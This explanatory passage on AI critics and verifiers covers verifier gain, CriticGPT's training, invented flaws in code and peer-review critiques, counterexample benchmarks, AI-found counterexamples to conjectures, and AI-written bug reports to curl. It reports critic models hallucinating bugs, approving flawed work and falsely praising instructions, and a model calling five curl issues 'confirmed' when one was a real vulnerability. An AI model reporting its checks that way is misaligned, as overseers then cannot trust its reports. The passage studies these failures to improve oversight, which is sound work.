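Arithmetic may explain some of this disagreement. Suppose a model solves 900 out of 1,000 problems. A critic accepts 95% of the 900 right answers, which is 855, and rejects 40% of the 100 wrong ones, which is 40. Its verdict is right 895 times, an accuracy of 89.5%. Accepting every answer would have given 90%, the same as the solver's accuracy.

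The critic is still useful even though the model verifies less accurately than it solves. It accepts 855 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 93.4% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 90% before verification. On very hard problems, where a model might solve only 5%, verification can easily be more accurate than solving. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72 in the olympiad test, so almost any competent judging of individual steps would look easier than solving.

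*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example above, the gain is 3.4 points. Across 37 open models and nine benchmarks, gains were largest when the critic came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when models checked their own answers. The more a critic's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more readily it accepted wrong answers.

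Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A completed Sudoku is quick to check, however long it took to solve, because the rules are short and the whole grid is visible. Checking the answer to a factual question takes roughly the same knowledge as answering it.

Using 14 open models and GPT-4o, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that critics catch the errors of weak solvers more easily than those of strong ones. Harder problems mostly made critics worse at recognising right answers, but had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Critics that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers to problems of medium difficulty, but this relationship was much less regular on easy and hard problems.

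A model can therefore verify well in one study and badly in another. A critic from a different family, checking a weak solver's Sudoku grids, has a far easier task than a model checking its own nearly correct answer to a chemistry question. The finding about strong solvers is the worrying one for AI oversight, because the answers people most need help checking come from the strongest systems.

Kong and colleagues compared models' solving and verification skills on 31 qualifying-exam problems that appeared in both tests. Better solvers tended to reject more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings), but they also tended to accept fewer correct proofs, with a correlation of −0.49. Solving ability correlated only weakly with overall verification scores, at 0.21. These correlations are rough because they come from eleven models and 91 proofs, but they suggest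 that strong solvers are stricter critics, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

### What an unchecked reason is worth

If a critic's reason for rejecting an answer is correct, its verdict must be correct too, but a correct verdict can come with a wrong reason. Any critic therefore gets the verdict right at least as often as it gets both the verdict and the reason right. The studies above suggest that the difference is often large for current critics.

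In the earlier worked example, the critic's verdict of "flawed" was right 63% of the time, but only 120 of its 380 counterexamples (32%) worked. So until someone runs a counterexample, the judge should believe it about half as much as the verdict.

Wrong reasons can do damage even when the verdict is right. Suppose a critic rejects the circle proof but mentions only the direction of the perpendicular vector. The prover might correct the sign and send the proof back with the fatal gap still in it. Or the judge might see, correctly, that the complaint is trivial and accept the proof, in which case the judge would have done better with only the verdict.

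A judge who can't check a critic's reason for a verdict should rely on how often the critic's verdicts have been right on similar answers. A detailed or well-written explanation should not make the judge more confident.

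## How often do critics report flaws that do not exist?

Critics sometimes reject answers that have nothing wrong with them, or list invented problems alongside real ones. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

To train a critic this way, people have to say which critiques are good, and that is hard when they don't know what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues got round this by paying contractors to put the bugs in, a step they called tampering:

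1. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug, as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. They ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
4. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description.

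Contractors used a seven-point scale to rate whether each critique caught the known bug, whether it missed anything severe, and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem". A separate reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique caught the known bug than about the other questions. The study's results on caught bugs are therefore more reliable than its results on bugs the critics made up.

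The team also added a search that runs each time the critic is used. A CriticGPT critique quotes a passage of code, comments on it, then moves on to another passage. The search forces the critic to begin a quotation, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model likes best, and forces another quotation from each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

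reward + λ × number of quoted passages

The number λ sets how much a critique's length, measured in quoted passages, adds to its score. Suppose one critique has a reward of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a reward of 1.4 and quotes four. The shorter critique scores higher when λ = 0.1 (2.2 to 1.8), but the longer one scores higher when λ = 0.5 (3.4 to 3.0).

In McAleese and colleagues' comparisons, CriticGPT and ChatGPT both produced far more nitpicks and invented problems than human critics did, though they also caught many more of the inserted bugs. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented problems than ChatGPT, but its rate was still "quite high". The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. For naturally occurring bugs, which an earlier rater had already caught, contractors preferred CriticGPT's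 critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time.

In one published example, CriticGPT reviewed code that encrypts a message. It flagged the code for importing its encryption library as `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" name `Cryptodome`. It also flagged the code for discarding the authentication tag, a short value that lets the receiver detect changes to the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug. The code does discard the tag, so the hallucinated bug is presumably the one about the name. Both comments sound equally expert, and a judge who didn't know the library would have to look up its documentation to tell which was wrong.

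The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

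The critic found real errors that people had missed. But the 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6%. In the other 76%, the reported problem either didn't exist or was too small to matter much. Some answers in the 24% may not be flawed either, since OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing hallucinated problems.

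The written critiques contained information that a bare verdict lacked. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models that judged only whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

### The trade-off between catching and inventing

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Suppose each claim has a 20% chance of identifying the real bug and a 15% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A critique with one claim catches the real bug 20% of the time and includes an invented one 15% of the time. With five claims, these figures rise to 67% and 56%.

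McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Raising λ likewise produces longer critiques that catch more real bugs and invent more. They said they didn't know which setting would be best for training.

People working with CriticGPT caught about as many problems as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, a better tradeoff than the critic could reach by itself at any setting. These contractors started from the critic's comments and often deleted some, but less often added their own. Much of their contribution was therefore checking individual claims, which is the judge's job in this approach to oversight.

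Code reviewers in 2026 show a similar trade-off. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared several tools with 1,505 reference comments on proposed changes to software:

| Reviewer | Reference comments matched | Share of its own comments that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Claude 4.8 Opus | 13% | 16% |
| OpenCodeReview | 12–20% | 25–38% |
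| Codex | 5% | 28% |

A reviewer can find a real problem that isn't in the reference set, so a match rate of 7% doesn't mean that 93% of the comments were false. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a separate category for valid suggestions unrelated to the known bug, and counts only wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comments as noise. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini produced more noise when prompted to look again for bugs they had missed. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) measures hallucination more directly and reports average rates from 19.3% for GPT-4o to 41.7% for a Llama model. The models with higher detection rates again tended to hallucinate more.

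A second check on each claim can improve the trade-off itself. OpenCodeReview passes its comments through an independent review step, which its developers credit for its higher precision. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides the critic into two parts. The first searches a proof for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Because this search also turns up more imaginary errors, the second part examines each reported error separately and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". Only a substantial error counts against the proof.

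Nie and colleagues tested this two-part critic on solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using the open model gpt-oss-120b for both parts. They set the threshold for rejection on a separate set of solutions, aiming to reject at most 10% of correct ones. The critic rejected 47 of 58 flawed solutions and 3 of 50 correct ones. When the same model instead voted sixteen times on each whole solution, it rejected 17 flawed solutions and 1 correct one.

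On research-level problems, the model was also much better at telling good from bad when it judged one proposed error at a time. Its score rose from 0.68 to 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports the idea that a specific claim is easier to judge than a whole answer, even when the same fallible model does the checking.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what they cost. Trębacz and colleagues value a reported bug that has a probability p of being correct as

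p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a report takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A report is then worth making if the chance that the bug is real is above 23%. If the report includes a failing input that takes only one minute to run, the threshold falls to 9%. A critic can therefore be wrong more often and still save time if its claims are quick to check.

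### False alarms on answers known to be correct

The CriticGPT evaluations used code with known bugs, so they don't show how often a critic rejects correct code. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of sound checkers on four kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, a player colours points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with obscure names for everything.

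| Puzzle | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

GPT-4 rejected 495 of the 500 answers on Mystery Blocksworld. Its accuracy was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting all 500.

These false alarms hurt GPT-4's results when it used its own critiques to revise its answers. It solved 16 of 100 colouring problems at the first attempt but only 2 with itself as critic, because it kept replacing correct colourings with worse ones. When a sound checker told it only whether each attempt was right, it solved 38. But in ordinary Blocksworld, where false alarms were rarer, self-criticism raised the number solved from 40 to 55.

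When GPT-4 critiqued graph colourings, it often reported conflicts along lines that weren't in the graph. A claim such as "Points 1 and 3 are both red and a line joins them" has the form of a valid counterexample, and anyone can check it by searching the list of lines. Without that check, a false claim like this looks like strong evidence against a correct answer.

That version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and models have improved a lot since, but false alarms were still common when Jin and Chen (2026) tested somewhat newer ones. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, they gave five models correct and faulty versions of over 700 short programs and asked whether each met its description. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

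GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python tasks, when given the first prompt. That rose to 58.5% with the second prompt and 73.2% with the third. With the third prompt, it caught 4 more faulty programs than with the first, but rejected 77 more correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. The fullest prompt produced more false rejections than the plain one for every model on all three sets of programs, though asking only for an explanation sometimes reduced them.

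Some of these rejections may be justified, because the descriptions are sometimes ambiguous and a critic can reasonably read one differently from the programmer who wrote the reference solution. This ambiguity could inflate the overall rates, but it doesn't explain why they rise when only the prompt changes.

Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge 50 official published Putnam solutions, and in a single reading it rejected more than 10% of them on average. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini also rejected more than 10% when they read each solution sixteen times and any objection counted as a rejection. This is partly because repeated readings give a critic more chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is 2% on each independent reading, the chance of at least one false alarm in sixteen readings is 28%.

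An apparent false alarm can also expose a mistake in the answer key. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 solutions that the olympiad test Hard2Verify counts as fully correct and found that five were flawed. One of the five, about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, included the false claim that every interior cut must run right across the big rectangle. A square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically, is a counterexample. The vertical cut stops in the middle, and no three pieces share a corner. A critic that pointed this out would have seemed to raise a false alarm.

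### Where invented flaws come from

Asking a critic to find flaws can lead it to report flaws that don't exist. In Jin and Chen's prompts, the verdict came before the explanation and the fix, so the extra reasoning in the explanation couldn't have caused the extra rejections. The request itself seems to have caused them. CriticGPT's search goes further by forcing the critic to start another comment where it might otherwise have stopped.

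Training can also lead a critic to report flaws that do not exist. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a bug, so it had few chances to learn when not to report one. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks when training a model to write code, since false alarms there don't waste programmers' time. For the reviewer that people use, they prioritized precision and accepted that it would catch fewer bugs, because people ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

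Many of the invented faults are misreadings of what the answer had to do. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave:

- 48.2% alleged a general error in the logic, often without a counterexample that anyone could test
- 14.1% added a requirement that the description didn't contain
- 13.2% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" where "at most" was needed
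- 11.7% misread the description

When a critic adds a requirement, it is often ignoring the conditions of the claim. For example, it might reject the second-largest-value function for crashing on `[5]`, a list with only one value. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, the equivalent in mathematics is a critic that applies a different convention from the author's or demands more generality than the theorem needs.

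Missing context causes some of these misreadings. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised fewer false alarms and caught more critical problems when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it was given only the proposed change.

Running the critic's correction can expose false alarms too. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the model's corrected version on the same tests. If both passed and behaved alike, the correction had made no meaningful difference, so they overturned the rejection. They also overturned it if the original passed and the correction failed. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though a few more faulty programs were accepted. However, this method used the benchmark's own tests, and someone who already has good tests has less need of a critic.

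### Invented criticism in peer review

A critique of a scientific paper is much harder to check by running something. A reviewer may write that the paper never compares its method with an obvious alternative, when the comparison is in an appendix. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic checkers can spot claims like this. They took human reviews of machine-learning papers and had a model rewrite selected sentences to include errors such as a wrong number or a false attribution. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicted or didn't support it.

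General-purpose fact-checking tools did little better than guessing on whole reviews. GPT-5.2 judged single sentences with 80% accuracy but whole reviews with only 58%. It caught 89% of the altered reviews, but its precision was 55%, which implies that it also wrongly flagged more than two-thirds of the unaltered ones.

Lin and colleagues trained models for the task that did far better, with the best reaching 90% accuracy on whole reviews. They also tried this kind of detector on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. It found all 20, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. That is around 250 false alarms, or more than twelve for each hallucination, and someone would have to check each one against the paper.

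Lin and colleagues' work measures how hard it is to separate invented criticism from fair criticism when the checker has to read a long paper. It doesn't show how often AI reviewers invent criticisms, because the experiment behind the 20 cases used human reviews, and the researchers chose how many errors to insert into the altered reviews.

### Critics that approve too much

Many critics accept flawed work more often than they report flaws that do not exist, as several did on the university-level proofs in Kong and colleagues' test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a manual check of 17 disputed judgments found 13 mistakes by the proof verifier. In ten of those, the verifier was too lenient,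 mostly by accepting proofs that lacked an important step.

Not every critic leans this way. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a specialised scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an AI system for open mathematical problems, reports both mistakes. A critic rejected one solution at every stage, although human referees later judged it correct up to minor revisions. On another problem, a critic accepted a solution that depended on a claim its cited references didn't prove.

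An approval can also contain false claims. In one case in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a human reviewer had objected that instructions for coding agents referred to a folder that didn't exist. The AI reviewer praised the instructions for describing the folders correctly.

*Theorist Toolbox* treats missed errors as the more dangerous kind, and for a single answer that is often right. A false alarm at least gives the judge something to look into, while a missed error gives no warning. But the number of each also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. Take the critic that accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of right ones, and give it 1,000 answers:

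| Share of answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 81 | 80% |
| 90% | 34 | 146 | 31% |

This critic tends to approve answers, yet when 90% of the answers are right, its false alarms outnumber its missed errors by more than four to one. Unless critics improve along with the systems they review, a growing share of their rejections will be false alarms, and judges will benefit more from checking a complaint before acting on it.

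## Can models find counterexamples that work?

Checking a critic's counterexamples is worthwhile only if some of them work. The earlier worked example assumed that half of a critic's counterexamples against flawed answers do. When Sinha and colleagues tested models on faulty programs in February 2025, the best model produced a working counterexample about one time in eleven.

### The REFUTE benchmark

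The REFUTE benchmark contains 324 faulty programs from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each is a nearly correct solution to a contest problem, and human experts had already found an input that breaks it. Codeforces doesn't publish long test inputs in full, so a model can't simply look up the answer.

The model receives the problem, the rules for valid inputs and the faulty program. It writes a second program that prints an input meant to make the faulty program fail. This lets it submit inputs too long to write out, such as a list of 200,000 numbers. The validator and the comparison with a hidden correct program, both described earlier, then determine whether the input counts.

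The table shows how often three of the models succeeded. The second column gives an estimate, based on each model's contest rating, of how many of the problems it could solve from scratch.

| Model | Problems it could probably solve | Counterexamples from a plain prompt | With a correct solution shown | With random search | With random search and a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.3% | not run |
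| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 15.1% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, found working counterexamples for 30 of the 324 programs, although its rating implied it could solve nearly half of the problems. The comparison is rough because the solving figure is an estimate and the bugs are subtle. Still, it is strong evidence against assuming that a model can show why someone else's solution fails just because it can solve the problem.

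Showing o3-mini a correct solution made no difference. Two programs for the same problem can use completely different methods, so seeing a correct one doesn't reveal the rare input on which the other fails.

### Testing against the wrong answer

People who hack contest programs often use random search, and Sinha and colleagues also prompted the models to try it:

1. Write a reference program that solves the problem.
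2. Write a generator that produces random valid inputs.
3. Run the reference and the faulty program on these inputs until their outputs differ.
4. Report the input on which they differ.

In this experiment, 35% of samples ended in an invalid counterexample, and 86% of those were invalid because the model's own reference program was wrong. So in about 30% of all samples, the model had found a real difference between two programs but attributed the error to the wrong one.

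This can happen with the second-largest-value function, which fails only when the largest value appears more than once. Suppose a critic writes a reference program that tracks the two largest values seen so far and starts both at zero. The reference handles `[3, 3, 1]` correctly, but on `[-1, -2]` it never updates either value and returns 0. The original function correctly returns −2. If the search reaches `[-1, -2]` first, the critic will report it as a counterexample, with a record of two program runs as evidence.

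This can easily be the most common outcome. Suppose the generator makes lists of ten whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The largest value appears twice in about 0.25% of these lists, while the reference gives a wrong answer on the roughly 1.1% that have fewer than two positive numbers. So the first difference the search finds will come from the critic's own bug about four times in five.

Giving the search a correct reference program raised DeepSeek V3's success rate from 4.0% to 15.1% and more than doubled DeepSeek R1's. V3's new rate was higher than o3-mini's under any condition, even though V3 was a much weaker programmer. Much of the difficulty was therefore in knowing the right output. But finding an input that exposed the bug was also hard, since V3 still failed to break about 85% of the programs even with the reference.

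### Better tools for breaking programs

The REFUTE scores are for models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Researchers have since built larger datasets and better tools for the same task. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains 288,617 inputs that people had used to break contest programs for 5,578 problems. The agent in *CodeHacker* (2026) attacks programs that pass a local set of tests but fail the official ones, so each target has a known bug that the local tests miss.

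*Solvita* (2026) describes a system for competitive programming that includes an agent called the Hacker. The Hacker reads a program and can run small experiments to check for possible weaknesses. It then chooses one of three kinds of attack: inputs that expose faulty logic, inputs large enough to overload the program, or inputs designed to defeat its hashing (a way of storing data for quick lookup). If the validator rejects an input, the Hacker repairs it and tries again.

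Running code and validating inputs still don't give the critic the correct output, and not having it was the main problem in the random-search experiment. Crashes and timeouts avoid that problem because the judge can detect them without the correct output.

A formal specification can also replace the reference program. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a model proposes an input that should violate the specification, and a proof tool must prove that it does. For the second-largest-value function, the specification might require the output to be smaller than the largest number in the list. The function returns 3 on `[3, 3, 1]`, so the tool can prove a violation.

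The system also checks that the tool can't prove "false" from the same assumptions. Without this check, a model could propose an impossible input, such as an empty list that contains a 3. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the tool could "prove" a violation that no real input causes.

Another version uses a bounded model checker, which searches a program's possible runs while limiting how many times each loop repeats. If it finds a run that violates the specification, that run is the refutation. Any other result, including a search that finds nothing, counts as an abstention.

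### False statements in mathematics

Early scores on mathematical tests were also modest. CounterMath, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,216 university-level problems that require reasoning with counterexamples. Zouak and colleagues report that the best large model reached an F1 score of 60.1, with a language model doing the grading.

Li and colleagues used a translation model to turn CounterMath into 1,058 formal problems so that Lean could check the answers. Their fine-tuned model solved substantially more of them than the other models they tested. They reported the number solved instead of a percentage because some translations were inaccurate. A translation error can turn a false statement into a true one, which has no counterexample.

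Writing formal proofs has become much easier since then. By 29 October 2026, four models had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of writing machine-checked proofs, and the cheapest of the three listed at the top cost 56 cents per test. A formal disproof is a proof that the statement is false, so the same skill applies. The critic still has to find a counterexample, and someone has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

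In a post quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, a mathematician working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem described a case that closely matches a critic's job. He had Claude Fable and ChatGPT write an account of a theory he needed, then gave it to Logos, a company whose AI tool writes formal proofs. Logos reported that one claim was false and that it had an explicit counterexample. He looked at the example and agreed the text was wrong.

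### Open conjectures

AI systems were finding counterexamples to conjectures before general-purpose language models could. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning did this for conjectures about graphs. The system decides which lines to include in a graph and gets a reward based on how far the graph violates the conjecture. This works well when the conjecture is an inequality, because the reward shows whether the system is getting closer to a counterexample.

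Language models can now attempt conjectures without such a score. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues tested how often models succeed on ordinary open problems, using 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all of them, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained.

| Model | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost per conjecture |
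|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. If the median costs are typical, the three rounds cost about $400 in total. Each result then went to a fresh copy of the model that proposed it for review, and 84% passed. This is weaker evidence than a mechanical check or an expert's review, because the copy may miss the same errors as the original.

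About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two rounds were simple objects that a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. Some, such as the trivial group, which has only one element, and a graph with a single point, probably exploited careless wording. These may satisfy a conjecture's conditions as written even though the author meant to exclude them. In that case, the author can often add the missing condition and keep the conjecture.

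Suvrit Sra, a mathematician in Munich, set stricter rules for a collection of more than fifteen counterexamples that he found with GPT Pro. Each counterexample in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) must refute a statement that was already public, satisfy all of that statement's original conditions, and come with evidence that others can verify independently.

One entry concerns a 2009 question about whether the coefficients of certain polynomials always stay below a bound. GPT-5 Pro's counterexample is short enough to write on one line:

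p = (5S − 4x₁)(5S − 4x₂)(5S − 4x₃)(5S − 4x₄)(5S − 4x₅), where S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

When Sra expanded p in the form the question uses, one coefficient was 7,125, above the bound of 5 × 1,281 = 6,405. The polynomial doesn't answer two neighbouring questions on the same 2009 list, so those needed other counterexamples. GPT-5.6 Pro produced one of these on 30 July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 fixed a bug in it eleven days later.

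### A worked case: the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 found the counterexample with help from a prompt that included encouragement.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which in three dimensions take three numbers and return three numbers, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

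Alpöge's counterexample takes (x, y, z) to these three values:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To show that nothing can undo this map, it is enough to find two inputs with the same output. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term except z disappears. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so:

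F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is the same, and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives it, so nobody could tell from the output alone which of the three inputs produced it.

The other half of the check is to show that the map meets the conjecture's condition, which means computing nine derivatives and combining them into the determinant. Everything cancels except −2. The calculation is tedious by hand but easy with algebra software, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it with a short piece of Mathematica code.

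In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London, says the counterexample had already passed a check in Lean, a proof assistant, when he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it independently in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and also proves that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

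Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that either of the two properties is easy to get alone. The map (x², y, z) sends x and −x to the same place, but its determinant is 2x, which isn't constant. The map (x, y + x², z) has a constant determinant of 1, but subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it, so no two points land in the same place.

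The mathematician Terence Tao concluded that brute force was very unlikely to have found the example, after comparing the number of coefficients to choose with the number of conditions they must meet. A general map of this degree has 360 coefficients. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that the map's determinant could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which have to vanish.

A good starting point makes the search much easier. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the guess that the third coordinate might be x + x²y + x³z, and reaches essentially the same map by elementary steps. But the paper came after Alpöge's announcement, and knowing that a counterexample exists is a large advantage.

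The check shows that the map works but not why. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that it would be nice to have a story as well. Two days after the announcement, Tao explained much of the reason on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, depending on which factor is kept separate. The map comes from this kind of multiplication, which is why three inputs share an output.

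The counterexample doesn't apply to the two-dimensional conjecture, which was still unsolved in November 2026, according to *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (2026).

### When a counterexample needs its own proof

Few important conjectures are disproved by something short enough to fit in a social media post. The sum-product conjecture of Erdős and Szemerédi concerns how many different results you get by adding and multiplying pairs of numbers from a finite set. For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven different sums and nine different products (a number may be paired with itself). The conjecture was that a large set of n numbers must have nearly n² different sums or nearly n² different products.

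No single set can refute the conjecture, because "nearly" allows a constant factor, and any one set is consistent with the conjecture if that constant is small enough. A counterexample has to be an infinite sequence of larger and larger sets, and only a proof can show that the sums and products both stay too few.

Four mathematicians found such a construction in 2026, inspired by an OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) then presented further disproofs by an AI agent that plans, writes and critically reviews proofs. To verify one of these disproofs, a judge has to check a proof about infinitely many sets, so they lack much of the advantage of a short counterexample.

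It can take a long proof to show that a counterexample meets a conjecture's conditions, even when the counterexample is just two objects. Connes's rigidity conjecture was that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. Two different groups with the same algebra would refute it if both met its conditions. One condition, known as ICC, is that every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹, where h is any element of the group.

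OpenAI announced a disproof on 1 August 2026. Later that month, Sra's paper reported an allegation that the disproof was invalid because the AI had used a group with an infinite centre. An element of the centre has no conjugate except itself, so such a group would fail the ICC condition. But *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) describes OpenAI's groups as meeting the condition, and gives a separate pair of groups that also refutes the conjecture.

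Zhou's pair makes the allegation much less important. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that the conjecture would be false even if someone found a flaw in OpenAI's argument. But Zhou's result doesn't confirm all of OpenAI's theorem, which gives infinitely many different groups that share the same algebra.

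## What changes when a bug report must include a failing run?

In everyday software work, critiques of code arrive as bug reports, and maintainers, the often small group of people who look after a program, judge them. If a report only asserts a fault, a maintainer has to find out whether the fault exists. If it includes a reproducer, a script or input that makes the fault happen, the maintainer can start by running that. This matters more now that models write the reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that prompting a model to find a "problem" in code takes little effort, but responding to the report takes a lot of time and work.

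### The curl project's reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars and servers. The project used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. During 2025 it received a growing flood of worthless AI-written reports.

Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several measures in response, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. These measures all targeted the reporters, and none made a false report easier to recognise. The project shut down its reward scheme on 1 February 2026.

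The reports then got much better. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all involved AI. Yet 15–16% identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024.

A model's claim to have confirmed a bug was still weak evidence. In May, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that the curl security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low in severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation.

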